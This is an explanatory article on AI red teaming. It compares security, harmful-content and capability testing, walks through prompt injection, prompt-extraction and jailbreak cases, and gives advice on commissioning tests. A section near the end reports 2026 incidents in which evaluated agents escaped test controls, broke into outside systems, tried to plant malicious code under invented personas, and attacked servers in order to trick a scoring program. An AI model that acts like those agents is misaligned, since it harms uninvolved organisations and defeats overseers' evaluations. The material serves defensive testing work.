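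Someone who extracts the second prompt might be able to use its access key to connect to the document search directly and read everything the key opens. With the owner's permission, the tester can use a dummy document to check where the key works and what it opens. A working key to every file in the company is a far more serious finding than an expired key.

The model doesn't need the key, because the surrounding software connects to the document search. The developer should cancel the key, since somebody may already have copied it, and store a new one in that software. Telling the model never to reveal the key would still leave it in the prompt. A tester who sees the key while reviewing the product's configuration should report it even if every attempt to extract it fails.

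In the third version, the document search can open every file, and the system prompt tells the model that only managers may read salary records. An employee who has never seen the prompt could try claiming to be a manager or planting an instruction. The tester can prove the flaw by replacing the model with a stub that requests a salary record on behalf of an ordinary employee. If the search returns the record, access control outside the model is missing.

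In a demonstration described in *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025), the security company Tenable used a simple prompt injection to get past an agent's controls, making it disclose credit card data and book a trip for $0. Keeping the agent's prompt secret would not have made up for controls that an attacker could bypass this way.

An attacker who read the third prompt would learn which records exist and which role to claim, so the leak makes the attack easier. But a developer who only hid the prompt would leave the salary records open to anyone who guessed those details. Once the search enforces the employee's access rights, the tester can close the finding, even if the assistant still reveals the old rules when asked.

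The three cases mostly support OWASP's view. Reporting every leak as a vulnerability would exaggerate the first case and could lead to the wrong repair in the other two. But a tester who ignored every leak could miss the key altogether, and one who stopped at the screenshot might never try the salary records.

### When disclosure alone matters

Some prompts are valuable in themselves. A small company might sell a tutoring assistant built from a hosted model and a long prompt that teachers helped write over several months. A competitor who extracted that prompt could copy much of the product, even though the prompt contained no password and enforced no permissions. The developer can't withhold the teaching instructions from the model, because it uses them to teach. They could move some of the work into ordinary software, and SecureFlag recommends limiting request rates and monitoring for extraction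 attempts. These measures only make copying slower or easier to notice.

Disclosure can also weaken rules that depend on secrecy. If the mailbox assistant's prompt lists the signs of a fraudulent email, a fraudster who reads the list can write a message that avoids them. Conventional fraud detection has the same weakness, which is why banks don't usually publish the patterns that trigger a review. The tester can measure how much the leak helps a fraudster by writing fraudulent emails with and without the list and comparing how many of each the assistant flags.

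A prompt may hold confidential facts, such as a customer's name or the date of an unannounced merger. The developer can remove them from the prompt, but unlike an access key, a fact can't be cancelled once someone has read it. The tester should therefore report who could have extracted the facts and for how long.

It also matters who receives the prompt. When an employee asks the mailbox assistant for its instructions, the text stays in that employee's session. If a stranger's email makes the assistant send its system prompt to an outside address, the tester has found a way to extract text from the product. That is evidence of a serious flaw even if the prompt contains only tone instructions, because the assistant might send the employee's mail the same way. To check, the tester should repeat the attack with a dummy contract in place of the prompt.

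## Is a harmful answer a security flaw?

An offensive answer, like a leaked system prompt, makes a striking screenshot. Suppose an employee asks the mailbox assistant to play the villain in a story, and it writes an abusive poem about a colleague. The developer didn't want that, but nobody has opened a file or sent a message without permission. A security tester might leave the poem out of the report, while someone hired to look for harmful content might list it first.

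Both testers would probably call their work red teaming. In *Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study of practitioners, one participant described the job as "simulating adversarial hackers" to find flaws in networks and systems, while another compared it to online content moderation. *Security practices in AI development* (Spelda and Stritecky, 2025) says the term covers any testing procedure that can uncover harmful capabilities in a supposedly safe model. Companies often don't publish the details of their red teaming, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026). If a supplier says it has red-teamed the model behind the mailbox assistant, the owner should ask what the testers were trying to find.

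### Three tests with one name

Security testers try to read data, change it or use a system without permission. Content testers look for answers that are illegal, abusive or dangerous to the reader. Capability testers measure whether a model could do something dangerous, such as break into computers or help make a biological weapon, if somebody wanted it to.

| | Security | Harmful content | Dangerous capabilities |
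|---|---|---|---|
| Who could suffer | The owner, and anyone whose data or account the product can reach | The user, or the people the content describes | People outside the product, whom somebody might attack with the model's help |
| Does the harm require an attacker? | Usually | No | Usually |
| What counts as failure | Somebody does something that their permissions forbid | An answer breaks the content policy | No single answer, but a high score calls for stronger safeguards |
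| Who judges the result | Security testers | Policy staff, with doctors, psychologists or lawyers where needed | Specialists in the dangerous subject |
| Who usually makes the repair | The product's developer | The model's maker through training, or the product's developer with filters | The model's maker, by adding safeguards or restricting access |

Microsoft's testers imitate people who deliberately get around a model's safety training, and also ordinary users who come across harmful content by accident. Only the first group is looking for that content, and Bullwinkel and colleagues consider the accidental case "probably worse" when both get the same answer.

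A harmful answer is harder to assess than a conventional security flaw. The tester may not know how often the prompt will work, why it worked, or whether other people would consider the answer harmful. Prompt injections can be just as unpredictable, but if one sends a contract to a stranger, that is clearly a failure. By contrast, whether a joke about a nationality is hateful can depend on the country, the audience and the company's policy.

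The people who write the test prompts help to decide what harm means. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed 22 practitioners, 20 of whom treated red teaming as a search through a vast number of possible prompts for ones that make a model fail. The other two, who had backgrounds in language processing, treated it as detecting content that fitted a known category, such as hate speech. A tester who takes the first approach will report how many attacks worked and how varied they were, while one who takes the second will report how well the results match labels that people agreed on beforehand, so an owner can't compare their numbers. The researchers excluded projects about security exploits when recruiting, so the study doesn't show how security testers think about the question.

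#### What a capability test measures

Developers often test a model's hacking skills with a capture-the-flag challenge. They hide secret information, called the flag, on a machine in a simulated network and tell the model to break in and get it. A model that finds the flag has done what the testers asked, so there is no flaw to repair. Developers use the results to decide what safeguards the model needs before release.

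The testers usually switch some safeguards off. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the company runs these tests without the safeguards in its released products to measure what the underlying model can do. This would be a mistake in an ordinary test of the mailbox assistant, because the owner needs to know what an attacker can do to it with its filters on.

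The owner of the mailbox assistant would normally leave capability tests to the model's maker, and even the maker can skip some of them. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that a small model probably has only rudimentary knowledge of chemical or biological weapons, so it may not need a test for that risk.

Some tests examine both whether a model will produce harmful content and what an attacker could do with it. Microsoft's testers wanted to know whether a leading model could run telephone-style scams. Their prompt got the model to accept the task by stating that nobody would be harmed, and it also listed persuasion tactics. They then connected the model to software that turned its text into speech and the listener's speech into text. The test showed that the model would agree to write something it should refuse and that a criminal could build a working scam system with it. The testers did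 not report how many people would have fallen for the scam.

### One framework for an attacker and a user in distress

Microsoft's testers use the same headings for content failures as for security attacks. The table applies those headings to three cases that Bullwinkel and colleagues describe. "Actor" means the person the testers imitate.

| | Video-processing service | Chatbot | Image generator |
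|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | An attacker | A user in distress | An average user |
| Techniques | Scan the service, then upload a malicious video file | Hold conversations of several turns as someone with depressive thoughts or an intention to self-harm | Describe people without giving their gender, such as "a secretary" and "a boss" |
| Weakness | An outdated component that makes requests on the attacker's behalf | Unsuitable safety training | Bias in the model |
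| Impact | Access to internal resources and higher privileges | Possible harm to the user's mental health | Pictures that reinforce stereotypes |

The framework works for all three, but its security vocabulary sometimes fits badly. In the chatbot case, Microsoft's record lists "Defense Evasion" as a tactic, although a person in distress isn't trying to evade anything.

The video case has a clear standard, because an outsider should not be able to reach the service's internal resources. For the chatbot, the testers had to help write the standard. When the report came out in January 2025, they were still working with research colleagues and experts in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines that describe realistic scenarios, give examples of acceptable and risky replies, and sort the possible harm to the user by severity.

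To test the image generator for bias, the testers sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the gender of the people in the pictures by hand. They needed many pictures because only the proportion can show a bias. One stolen contract is enough to prove a security flaw, but one picture of a male boss with a female secretary would prove nothing, since such offices exist.

Suppose the boss was a man in 45 of the 50 pictures. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the generator's true rate would then be about 78 to 97 per cent. That is clearly more than half, but somebody still has to decide whether the target should be half or the real share of bosses who are men, because no access rule will settle that.

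### How Microsoft's work changed

Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018 to look for ordinary security flaws and ways to fool older kinds of machine-learning models. In 2021 the team still worked mainly on application security. After ChatGPT appeared in 2022, Microsoft began adding language models to its products, starting with Bing Chat in February 2023, and the team increasingly tested for harmful content. By October 2024 it had carried out more than 80 operations.

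The change followed a change in the technology being tested. A model that sorts files into safe and malicious cannot write hate speech or advise someone in distress, but a chatbot can do both in any conversation. Security remained important, and the team still looked for stolen data, leaked credentials and ways to run an attacker's code. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that agents have increased the security risks again.

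### The same trick in a chatbot and in an agent

Microsoft's framework treats a jailbreak as a technique and uses only the impact to determine whether a failure concerns security or content. This distinction is useful because the villain story can produce only text in a chatbot with no tools, but it might also lead the mailbox assistant to search for a document or send a message.

The employee who asked for the abusive poem could have written one without help. But suppose a stranger puts the story in an email, and the assistant sends the poem to every customer from the employee's account. That would be a security flaw even if the poem were inoffensive, because a stranger would have used the account without the employee's permission.

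| Event | Content failure? | Security failure? |
|---|---|---|
| An employee gets an abusive poem, which stays on the screen | Yes | No |
| A stranger's email makes the assistant send the poem to customers | Yes | Yes |
| A stranger's email makes the assistant send out a contract with a polite note | No | Yes |
| A colleague's message hints at self-harm, and the assistant leaves this out of its summary | Yes, although every word of the summary is harmless | No |

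A content filter would miss the stolen contract because a polite note and a contract contain nothing offensive. The poor summary involves no attacker and never leaves the employee's screen, so a check on outgoing addresses would miss it.

Some security engineers would object that the poem in the first row is a security flaw too, because safety training is a control and the story got past it. A conventional tester would report a broken lock even on an empty room. This is a reasonable argument for recording the jailbreak but a poor one for rating it as highly as the stolen contract, since a flaw's severity depends largely on what it exposes.

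The poem may also be a sign that the same story could get the assistant to misuse its tools, but the tester has to check, because a model that writes insults in character may still refuse to email a file. The tester can keep the story, ask the assistant to send a dummy contract instead of writing a poem, and try this both as the employee and from a stranger's email. If the assistant sends the contract only for the employee, who could have sent it anyway, the developer can treat the poem as a content problem.

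### One team or two?

The strongest practical reason for a joint team is that one weakness can have both kinds of effect, and a specialist in one may miss the other. Sinha and colleagues add that security teams would learn about AI, and AI teams would learn to test the software around the model. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) also argue for mixed teams that include policy experts to look for conflicts with regulations.

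But few people could do all of these jobs. Microsoft's testers found that a language model could reliably judge simple matters, such as whether a reply contained hate speech, but not answers about medicine, cybersecurity or weapons. In several operations they had to bring in specialists for material that neither they nor a model could assess. A company might need such a specialist for two days, but it needs someone who understands mail permissions throughout a test of the mailbox assistant.

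The results are also hard to rank on one scale. A security team can rate a flaw by what the attacker gains and how easily. Suppose testers find that a stranger can read an employee's calendar, and that the assistant sometimes responds coldly to an employee who mentions suicide. Scoring both 7 out of 10 would suggest a precision that nobody has. The owner could better decide what to repair first by seeing them on separate lists, each with its own scale explained.

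The two kinds of finding may also go to different people. The product's developer can fix the mail server if it accepts a forbidden address. If a hosted model writes abuse, the developer can add a filter but has to ask the model's maker to retrain it. The same jailbreak may work on several companies' models, so telling one company may not be enough. Majumdar and colleagues favour a shared reporting centre, where a company could subscribe to reports about its own model and a government agency to reports about effects on cybersecurity. Capability results may need tighter limits on sharing, because a detailed account of how a model helped with a weapon could help someone else make one.

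Content testers may have to read far more disturbing material than most people ever see, including descriptions of violence, self-harm and child abuse. Majumdar and colleagues cite research finding that such work can harm testers psychologically and make them less productive. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that teams need ways for testers to stop when they have had enough, and resources to support their mental health. Someone hired to test mail servers has not necessarily agreed to do this work, which is a good reason to let people opt out of it, even on a joint team.

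For the mailbox assistant, security and content staff could sensibly plan the attacks together and judge the results separately. Everyone would see the same transcripts, so the person who notices the abusive poem could pass the story to the person who tests the mail tool. Security staff would rate what the stranger gained, and content staff would rate what the customers read.

### When the system under test leaves the agreed scope

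Human testers who ignore the rules of engagement can lose their jobs or face prosecution. In a test of a model's hacking skills, the model is both the system under test and the attacker, and it has not signed an agreement to follow those rules.

In 2026, models under evaluation at two AI companies and a government institute acted against real systems or people outside the tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July several of its models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, then broke into parts of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Three outside researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). One of them, Greenblatt (2026), says in a summary of the report that the agents most often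 joined the attack to learn how the scoring program worked, so that they could trick it.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. In six of them, Claude models had gained access to the systems of three real organisations. The models were told in their prompt that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing partner had left the machines connected. The prompt did not limit where the models could look for the flag.

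The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had deliberately given agents internet access so that they could download tools. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents went beyond the test's scope in 10 of 122 runs. One agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to argue for it, but the project's human maintainer rejected the code. AISI had not told the agents to avoid such tactics, because earlier models had not seemed to need the instruction.

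The organisations and people the models targeted had never agreed to take part. A tester can write the scope into the model's prompt, and Anthropic thinks a clear statement of what was out of bounds would probably have prevented its incidents. OpenAI's experience suggests this isn't enough. One agent described the attack on Hugging Face as "arguably unauthorized" in its written reasoning, and the agents went on to attack more of the company's servers. Rules of engagement bind the people who run a test, so those people have to make sure the system cannot leave the scope, whatever it generates.

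Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published a month after the company's first account, says the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Anthropic has since added explicit limits in the prompt, checks that environments meant to be closed are closed, and monitoring that can interrupt a run.

The mailbox assistant is unlikely to break into another company, but it can send mail, and a tester may spend days trying to make it misuse that ability. If the test copy uses the company's real mail server and a real customer list, a successful attack could send every customer an abusive poem. The tester can prevent this by connecting the assistant to a mail server that records messages without delivering them. Before the first attack, the tester should send an ordinary message to an outside account they control and confirm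 that it doesn't arrive.

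## Is AI security testing a discipline of its own?

The owner of the mailbox assistant could hire an ordinary penetration testing firm, which would probably begin with the sign-in page, or an AI red teaming firm, which might begin by typing jailbreaks. If each firm tests only what it knows, nobody examines the connections between the model and the surrounding software. Practitioners disagree about whether to close that gap by extending conventional security testing to cover AI or by building a separate discipline.

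### How the boundary moved

Majumdar and colleagues trace the "red" in "red team" to a war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussia and red ones for the enemy. The red team played the Soviet Union in simulations that the RAND Corporation ran for the US government during the Cold War. The National Security Agency applied the idea to computers in the 1980s, using independent evaluators who acted as attackers and looked for weaknesses in classified systems.

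Microsoft set up its AI red team in this tradition in 2018. In mid-2023 NVIDIA and Google publicly described their own AI red teams, which combined people experienced in breaking into computer systems with machine-learning specialists.

By then the term "red teaming" was spreading to people with no background in security. Majumdar and colleagues recall that when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, few people in AI had heard of it unless they had worked in the military or cybersecurity. Less than a year later, thousands of visitors to DEF CON typed prompts into chatbots in what organisers called a red teaming exercise. In October 2023, President Biden's executive order on AI called for "rigorous standards for extensive red-team testing" before public release, as quoted in Carnegie Mellon University's *Supporting NIST’s Development of Guidelines on Red-teaming for Generative AI* (2024).

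*What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that defining red-teaming around prompts drops much of what the term meant in cybersecurity. Some experts it cites consider prompt attacks closer to stress testing, in which engineers push software to its limits. The narrow definition also leaves out AI systems that don't work with language, such as the malware classifiers that criminals try to fool.

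*Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) helps explain the confusion by tracing public red teaming of AI to two sources. One is the military and cybersecurity practice of attacking plans and systems. The other is technology companies' habit of asking users to report flaws and objectionable content. When a DEF CON visitor got a chatbot to insult someone, the activity was called red teaming, a term from security, but it resembled content moderation.

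### OWASP's eight phases

OWASP's position has shifted. In *AI Red Teaming & Evaluation Guidelines Initiative*, an early proposal for OWASP's work on AI red teaming, Sankar and Dunn called the practice "predominantly a de-risking activity; not pen testing". They reasoned that a language model accepts an unlimited range of inputs, so testers have to infer what it knows by comparing its answers with known facts. The guide OWASP published in January 2025 also covered the software around the model.

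OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026), published on 20 October, sets out eight phases that a conventional tester would recognise. NeuralTrust (2026), an AI security company that contributed to the manual, described the phases in July, when a draft was open for public comment. The table compares NeuralTrust's description with a conventional test.

| Phase | Conventional counterpart | What AI adds |
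|---|---|---|
| Planning | Agree on scope and rules of engagement | A wider mix of skills on the team |
| Reconnaissance | Collect names, ports and version numbers | Guess which model a product uses from how it refuses requests |
| Attack surface mapping | List the inputs | Trace data flows and the guardrails on them |
| Exploitation | Exploit a flaw | Prompt injection, jailbreaks, poisoned data, and attacks hidden in images or audio |
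| Persistence | Keep and extend the first access | Corrupt an agent's memory or tools so that the attack outlasts the conversation |
| Impact assessment | Establish what an intruder gains | Little, apart from different things to lose |
| Reporting | Describe the flaw and rate its risk | Success rates over repeated attempts |
| Remediation | Advise on repair and retest | Rerun successful attacks automatically after each change |

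None of the phases is new. Intruders have long installed software that survives a restart, and conventional testers look for ways to do the same, though persistence might look new to someone used to chatbots. Reporting changes most. A conventional tester with a reliable exploit has no use for pass@k, one of the measures NeuralTrust lists, which here means the chance that an attack succeeds at least once in *k* attempts.

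The matching phases of AI security testing and penetration testing are only weak evidence that the two practices are the same, because unrelated work can have similar phases. Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, divides red teaming into planning, attacking and reporting, but a bridge inspection could be divided in much the same way. The rules of engagement are better evidence because they come from security testing in particular. But deciding whether an answer would harm a distressed user requires knowledge that no phase of a penetration test supplies.

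### The Carnegie Mellon position

In September 2025, Sinha and colleagues argued that AI red teaming is a "domain-specific evolution" of cyber red teaming. In their view, AI is another new technology for security testers to learn, as the internet, cloud services and connected household devices were. They identify three properties that set AI apart: people use it for tasks that ordinary software does badly, such as translation; it fails in ways nobody predicted; and even its developers often can't explain a failure. They think each property calls for new techniques, but they see no need for a new profession.

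They also argue that extending existing security testing practices to AI would be quicker and cheaper than starting again. Testers already have rules of engagement, methods for describing likely attackers, procedures for reporting flaws to vendors, and shared collections of tools such as Kali Linux and Metasploit. Sinha and colleagues give an example of poor coordination. Researchers reported a way to extract training data from OpenAI's models, and OpenAI patched it, but Google later released models with the same vulnerability.

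An earlier review by SEI, a Carnegie Mellon institute, covered 99 papers on AI red teaming and 69 on cyber red teaming. None of the AI papers reported planning before the engagement, scanning, vulnerability analysis or exploiting conventional software, and none of the cyber papers described a team exploiting an AI component. Adversa AI's *What Can Generative AI Red Teaming Learn from Cyber Red Teaming* adds that 93 of the 99 AI papers looked only at direct prompts and 8 reported responsible disclosure, which means telling the vendor before the public. These figures need some caution because Adversa sells AI security testing and its article elsewhere puts the share of jailbreaking attacks at 85 per cent. SEI (2026) names two main faults in AI red teaming: it concentrates on the model instead of the whole system, and it lacks a connection to real-world harm.

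The review shows that researchers in the two fields write about different topics. It is weaker evidence about what testers do, because someone writing about a new jailbreak has little reason to mention a contract or a port scan. Microsoft's AI red team does scan conventional software. It also built PyRIT, an open-source tool that it uses heavily to automate attacks, which is an exception to the complaint by Sinha and colleagues that such tools are mostly research code.

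### A flaw that no prompt would have found

The AI video-processing service that Microsoft's team attacked used an outdated software library for handling video files. The library had a server-side request forgery flaw, so the testers' malicious file could make it send requests to resources that outsiders could not reach.

Someone who tested only the model could have tried every technique in PIAtlas without finding this flaw, and retraining the model would not have fixed it. A conventional tester would look for it during discovery by comparing the library's version number with a database of known vulnerabilities, which is the kind of work the 99 AI papers left out.

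A test of only the conventional software would have missed other attacks, such as EchoLeak, in which Copilot followed instructions in an email. Some attacks could need flaws in both the model and the conventional software. If the mailbox assistant opened video attachments only when the employee asked, a stranger might email the malicious file with an instruction telling the assistant to open it. A model tester might dismiss the instruction as harmless because it only opens a file, while a web tester might rate the flaw in the video library as low risk because strangers can't reach it. Together, the two flaws would give the stranger access to the company's internal network.

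### The case for a separate discipline

Sinha and colleagues also describe the opposing view, that AI and software are fundamentally different, so their testers should concentrate on different problems. Its supporters propose separate centres to coordinate the disclosure of AI flaws, and separate bug bounties with their own rules. Some also fear that cybersecurity would impose the wrong structure on a field still changing quickly.

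In *AI Red Teaming*, an article about a panel of AI security practitioners, Peterson (2025) argues that AI security testing is a separate discipline. She says that AI red teaming "differs fundamentally" from traditional security practices, and that relying on existing IT or security teams to handle AI risks is "inadequate and potentially dangerous". Models behave differently depending on context, and some of their failures don't come from coding errors. Testing them requires knowledge of linguistics and psychology, and many successful testers are artists, writers or self-taught hackers.

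Peterson is a marketing manager at TrojAI, which sells security for AI models, so her employer benefits if companies believe their current testers can't do the job. Her point about skills still fits the interviews by Inie and colleagues, whose participants included an artist. But her examples of risk include AI systems with more access than their users, servers that require no login, and known flaws that nobody has patched. Penetration testers have looked for flaws like these for decades. She also wrote that conventional CVE databases don't capture prompt injection, but EchoLeak became public with a CVE number two months later. Even the dedicated AI security team she recommends would include security professionals.

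Sinha and colleagues reply that attackers take the easiest route, whether through a model or ordinary software. A tester who examines only one component can't tell whether the whole system is secure, because components that are safe individually can become unsafe when connected, and insecure components can be part of a secure system if the right controls surround them.

This is a good reason to test the model and the software together, but it doesn't settle who should receive the reports. Existing disclosure bodies already handle flaws in popular video libraries, which can affect thousands of products, just as a flaw in a hosted model can. A separate centre would be more useful for content failures, since a catalogue of software flaws has no obvious place for a report that a chatbot encourages self-harm. Separate bounties don't require a separate discipline either. Microsoft runs a bounty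 for AI with its own list of exclusions.

Conventional security companies have been buying AI security firms. OWASP (2026) lists five former sponsors of its AI project that larger companies had acquired by March, including Lakera (bought by Check Point) and SPLX (bought by Zscaler). The purchases show that vendors expect to sell both kinds of security to the same customers, but not that the testers work together.

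### Does AI testing belong within software testing?

In *AI Red Teaming*, a post for the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), Spring and Bawa go further than Sinha and colleagues. They place AI red teaming within AI testing, and AI testing within software testing, which has more than four decades of experience. They also answer three common claims about what makes AI special.

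The first claim is that AI testers have to consider safety as well as security. Spring and Bawa reply that safety also matters in conventional software, citing the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose software had a race condition that led to several deaths in 1986. Another claim is that AI must cope with situations its designers did not foresee. Spring and Bawa reply that the software in a car's automatic brakes must also handle slippery roads and unexpected pedestrians.

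They answer the third claim, that AI is unpredictable, by arguing that all software is "fundamentally probabilistic". Their examples include race conditions, the deliberate randomness in cryptography, and a 2021 flaw in the web server NGINX that could let an attacker take control by changing a few bytes of input. They also cite Rice's theorem, which implies that no general method can check every program for a given kind of behaviour.

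The first two replies are convincing, but the third mixes up different kinds of unpredictability. The NGINX flaw was hard to foresee, but once it was found, a developer could identify and correct the mistake. Rice's theorem rules out a method that works for every program, but engineers can still prove properties of particular programs. Neither example covers the case where a developer can't find the part of a model that made it follow instructions in a stranger's email.

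Spring and Bawa admit that AI requires some adaptation, but not "a drastically different approach". That is reasonable advice for organising the work, because a company that already tests its software can add AI tests to the same process. But someone still has to learn how to run and score those tests, and CISA had already received requests for penetration tests of language models when Spring and Bawa's post appeared.

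### What critics say about AI red teaming

Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) surveyed published research and recent examples of AI red teaming. They found that the exercises differed in their purpose, which was often vague, and in what was tested, who tested it and what happened to the results. They concluded that presenting red teaming as a cure for every AI risk verges on "security theater", a term for measures that look protective but achieve little. They did not say that red teaming is useless, and they thought companies might be doing it well in private. Feffer, Sinha and Heidari also helped write the 2025 position paper, so the two works don't independently support each other.

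CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* describes practical difficulties at GRT 2, a later public red teaming event. Automated tools could help once participants had a clearly defined test, but they could not help decide which failures to look for. The judges spent the weekend evaluating each report by hand, and what counted as a failure was often a matter of opinion. A penetration test of the mailbox assistant can avoid some of these difficulties if the owner states beforehand that no document may reach an outside address.

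IEEE Spectrum quotes another objection from Micah Zenko, who wrote a book on red teaming. Testers look for flaws so that someone can fix them, but if the system keeps changing, Zenko says, "we're just chasing the past". His objection applies more to hosted models than to the software around them.

Majumdar and colleagues argue that companies start red teaming too late. Red teams originally questioned whether a plan made sense, whereas AI companies usually test something they have already built. The researchers want red teams to take part in seven stages, from the first idea for a product to its retirement. At the first stage, a team might ask whether the mailbox assistant needs to send mail or only draft it. Removing the mail tool at that point takes a short discussion, but removing it after launch takes away a feature that employees use every day.

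This is sensible advice for designing a product, but it stretches the term "red teaming" to cover much of risk management. A hired tester usually arrives when the product is nearly finished. The product's owner can still use Majumdar and colleagues' questions without hiring anyone, but shouldn't expect a two-week test to answer them.

### What firms mean by the two names

In conventional security, a red team exercise differs from a penetration test in that it tests the defenders. AI security firms often make a different distinction. Peterson says that penetration tests and conventional red teams focus on networks, software and infrastructure, while AI red teams target a model's behaviour and outputs. But she also says that AI red teaming usually includes supporting infrastructure.

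Adversa would have an AI red team test a customer service chatbot by corrupting the database of answers it relies on, getting around request limits, and tricking staff into giving access to the administrator's page. NeuralTrust's account of the OWASP manual includes both prompt attacks and an assessment of how far the damage could spread. Under any of these descriptions, a firm could list the product's flaws without checking whether the company's security staff noticed the attack, which would be a penetration test by the older definition.

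For the mailbox assistant, the conventional distinction would look like this:

| | AI penetration test | AI red team exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Question | What flaws does the assistant have? | Could a fraudster steal a contract without anyone stopping it? |
| Who knows about it | The developer and IT staff | A few senior managers |
| Permitted routes | Every input on the agreed list | Whatever the imagined fraudster might use, including a phone call to the help desk |
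| Result | Findings, with success rates where the model is involved | An account of the attack and of when the defenders noticed it |

Prices vary as much as definitions. Forrester's *How To Build AI Red Teams That Actually Work* (2025) gives a range from $25,000 for basic automated testing to $200,000 for an assessment of the whole product, and either might be sold as AI red teaming.

Buyers can learn more about a firm by asking how it will test. Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder* (2026) summarises OWASP's criteria for choosing a vendor. Warning signs include stock jailbreaks presented as original work, a promise of complete coverage, and tests that check the model's answers but ignore its tool calls. Better firms repeat their attacks over several turns, have people check serious findings, and test products that keep information between sessions. A buyer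 could ask how the firm would find out whether a stranger's email can change what the assistant does in a later session.

### One engagement for the model and the software

An owner who wants both kinds of test can commission them as a single engagement, with two sets of skills and one plan.

#### Permission

The owner can authorise attacks on its own software and data, but not on the computers of the company that hosts the model. Testers may send that company thousands of requests that look like abuse, and it could suspend the account mid-test. Sinha and colleagues say that leading AI providers' usage policies often don't protect good-faith security researchers. The owner should therefore ask the host for written permission that covers the kinds of attack, the number of requests and the dates. This is usually unnecessary if the assistant runs an open-weight model on the owner's machines.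 Any outside company that runs the mail service or a connected tool may also have to agree to the test.

#### Rules of engagement

The rules need everything a conventional test requires, plus some additions for the model. They should say how many times testers will run each attack, who pays for the computing, and what happens if the model changes during the test. They should also name the attackers to imitate and the results that count as failures. Japan AISI tells organisations to confirm before testing starts whom to contact if something urgent happens. For the mailbox assistant, that contact might be a manager who can disconnect it if a message reaches a real customer.

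Sinha and colleagues set out duties for a product's owner and its testers. The owner defines the scope, gives the testers reasonable legal protection, and allows them to publish flaws after a grace period. The testers stay within the agreed limits and follow the disclosure policy. Both sides settle in advance who will report flaws to other affected companies. This matters more when the product depends on somebody else's model, because the owner may be unable to fix that model.

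#### Division of labour

*Organization Matters* lists limited collaboration between subject experts, red teamers, users and automated tools as an unresolved problem in AI red teaming. Putting two specialists on the same contract won't solve this if they work separately and only combine their findings at the end. The team should write into its plan what each person will pass on to the others.

| Work | Who leads | What they pass on |
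|---|---|---|
| Sign-in, access rights, file uploads and software versions | Web tester | Every route by which a stranger's text or file can get in |
| Responses to harmful tool calls, using a stub | Web tester and AI tester | A list of the harmful calls that the software accepts |
| Prompt injection, memory and guardrails | AI tester | Planted texts that work, with their success rates |
| Harmful content, if the owner wants it tested | Policy staff and subject specialists | Tricks that might also make the assistant misuse its tools |

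The web tester should start early, because the AI tester needs the list of routes to decide where to plant instructions. After that, a short daily meeting lets them connect findings that look minor separately, such as an old video library and an assistant that opens attachments on request.

#### The report

The owner needs one report because an attack can pass through several components. If two firms had tested Copilot separately before EchoLeak, one might have reported that an outsider's email could influence an answer, and the other that a link filter missed an unusual format. Each firm could reasonably have rated its finding moderate, and neither would have told Microsoft that an outsider could combine the two to steal data.

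For each finding, the report should trace the attack from the attacker's first message to the damage and show which component failed at each step. Steps that depend on the model need a success rate, while one demonstration is usually enough for steps in ordinary code. The report can list prompt injection as a continuing class of weakness, record each working attack separately, and put content failures in their own list. Each repair needs a named owner.
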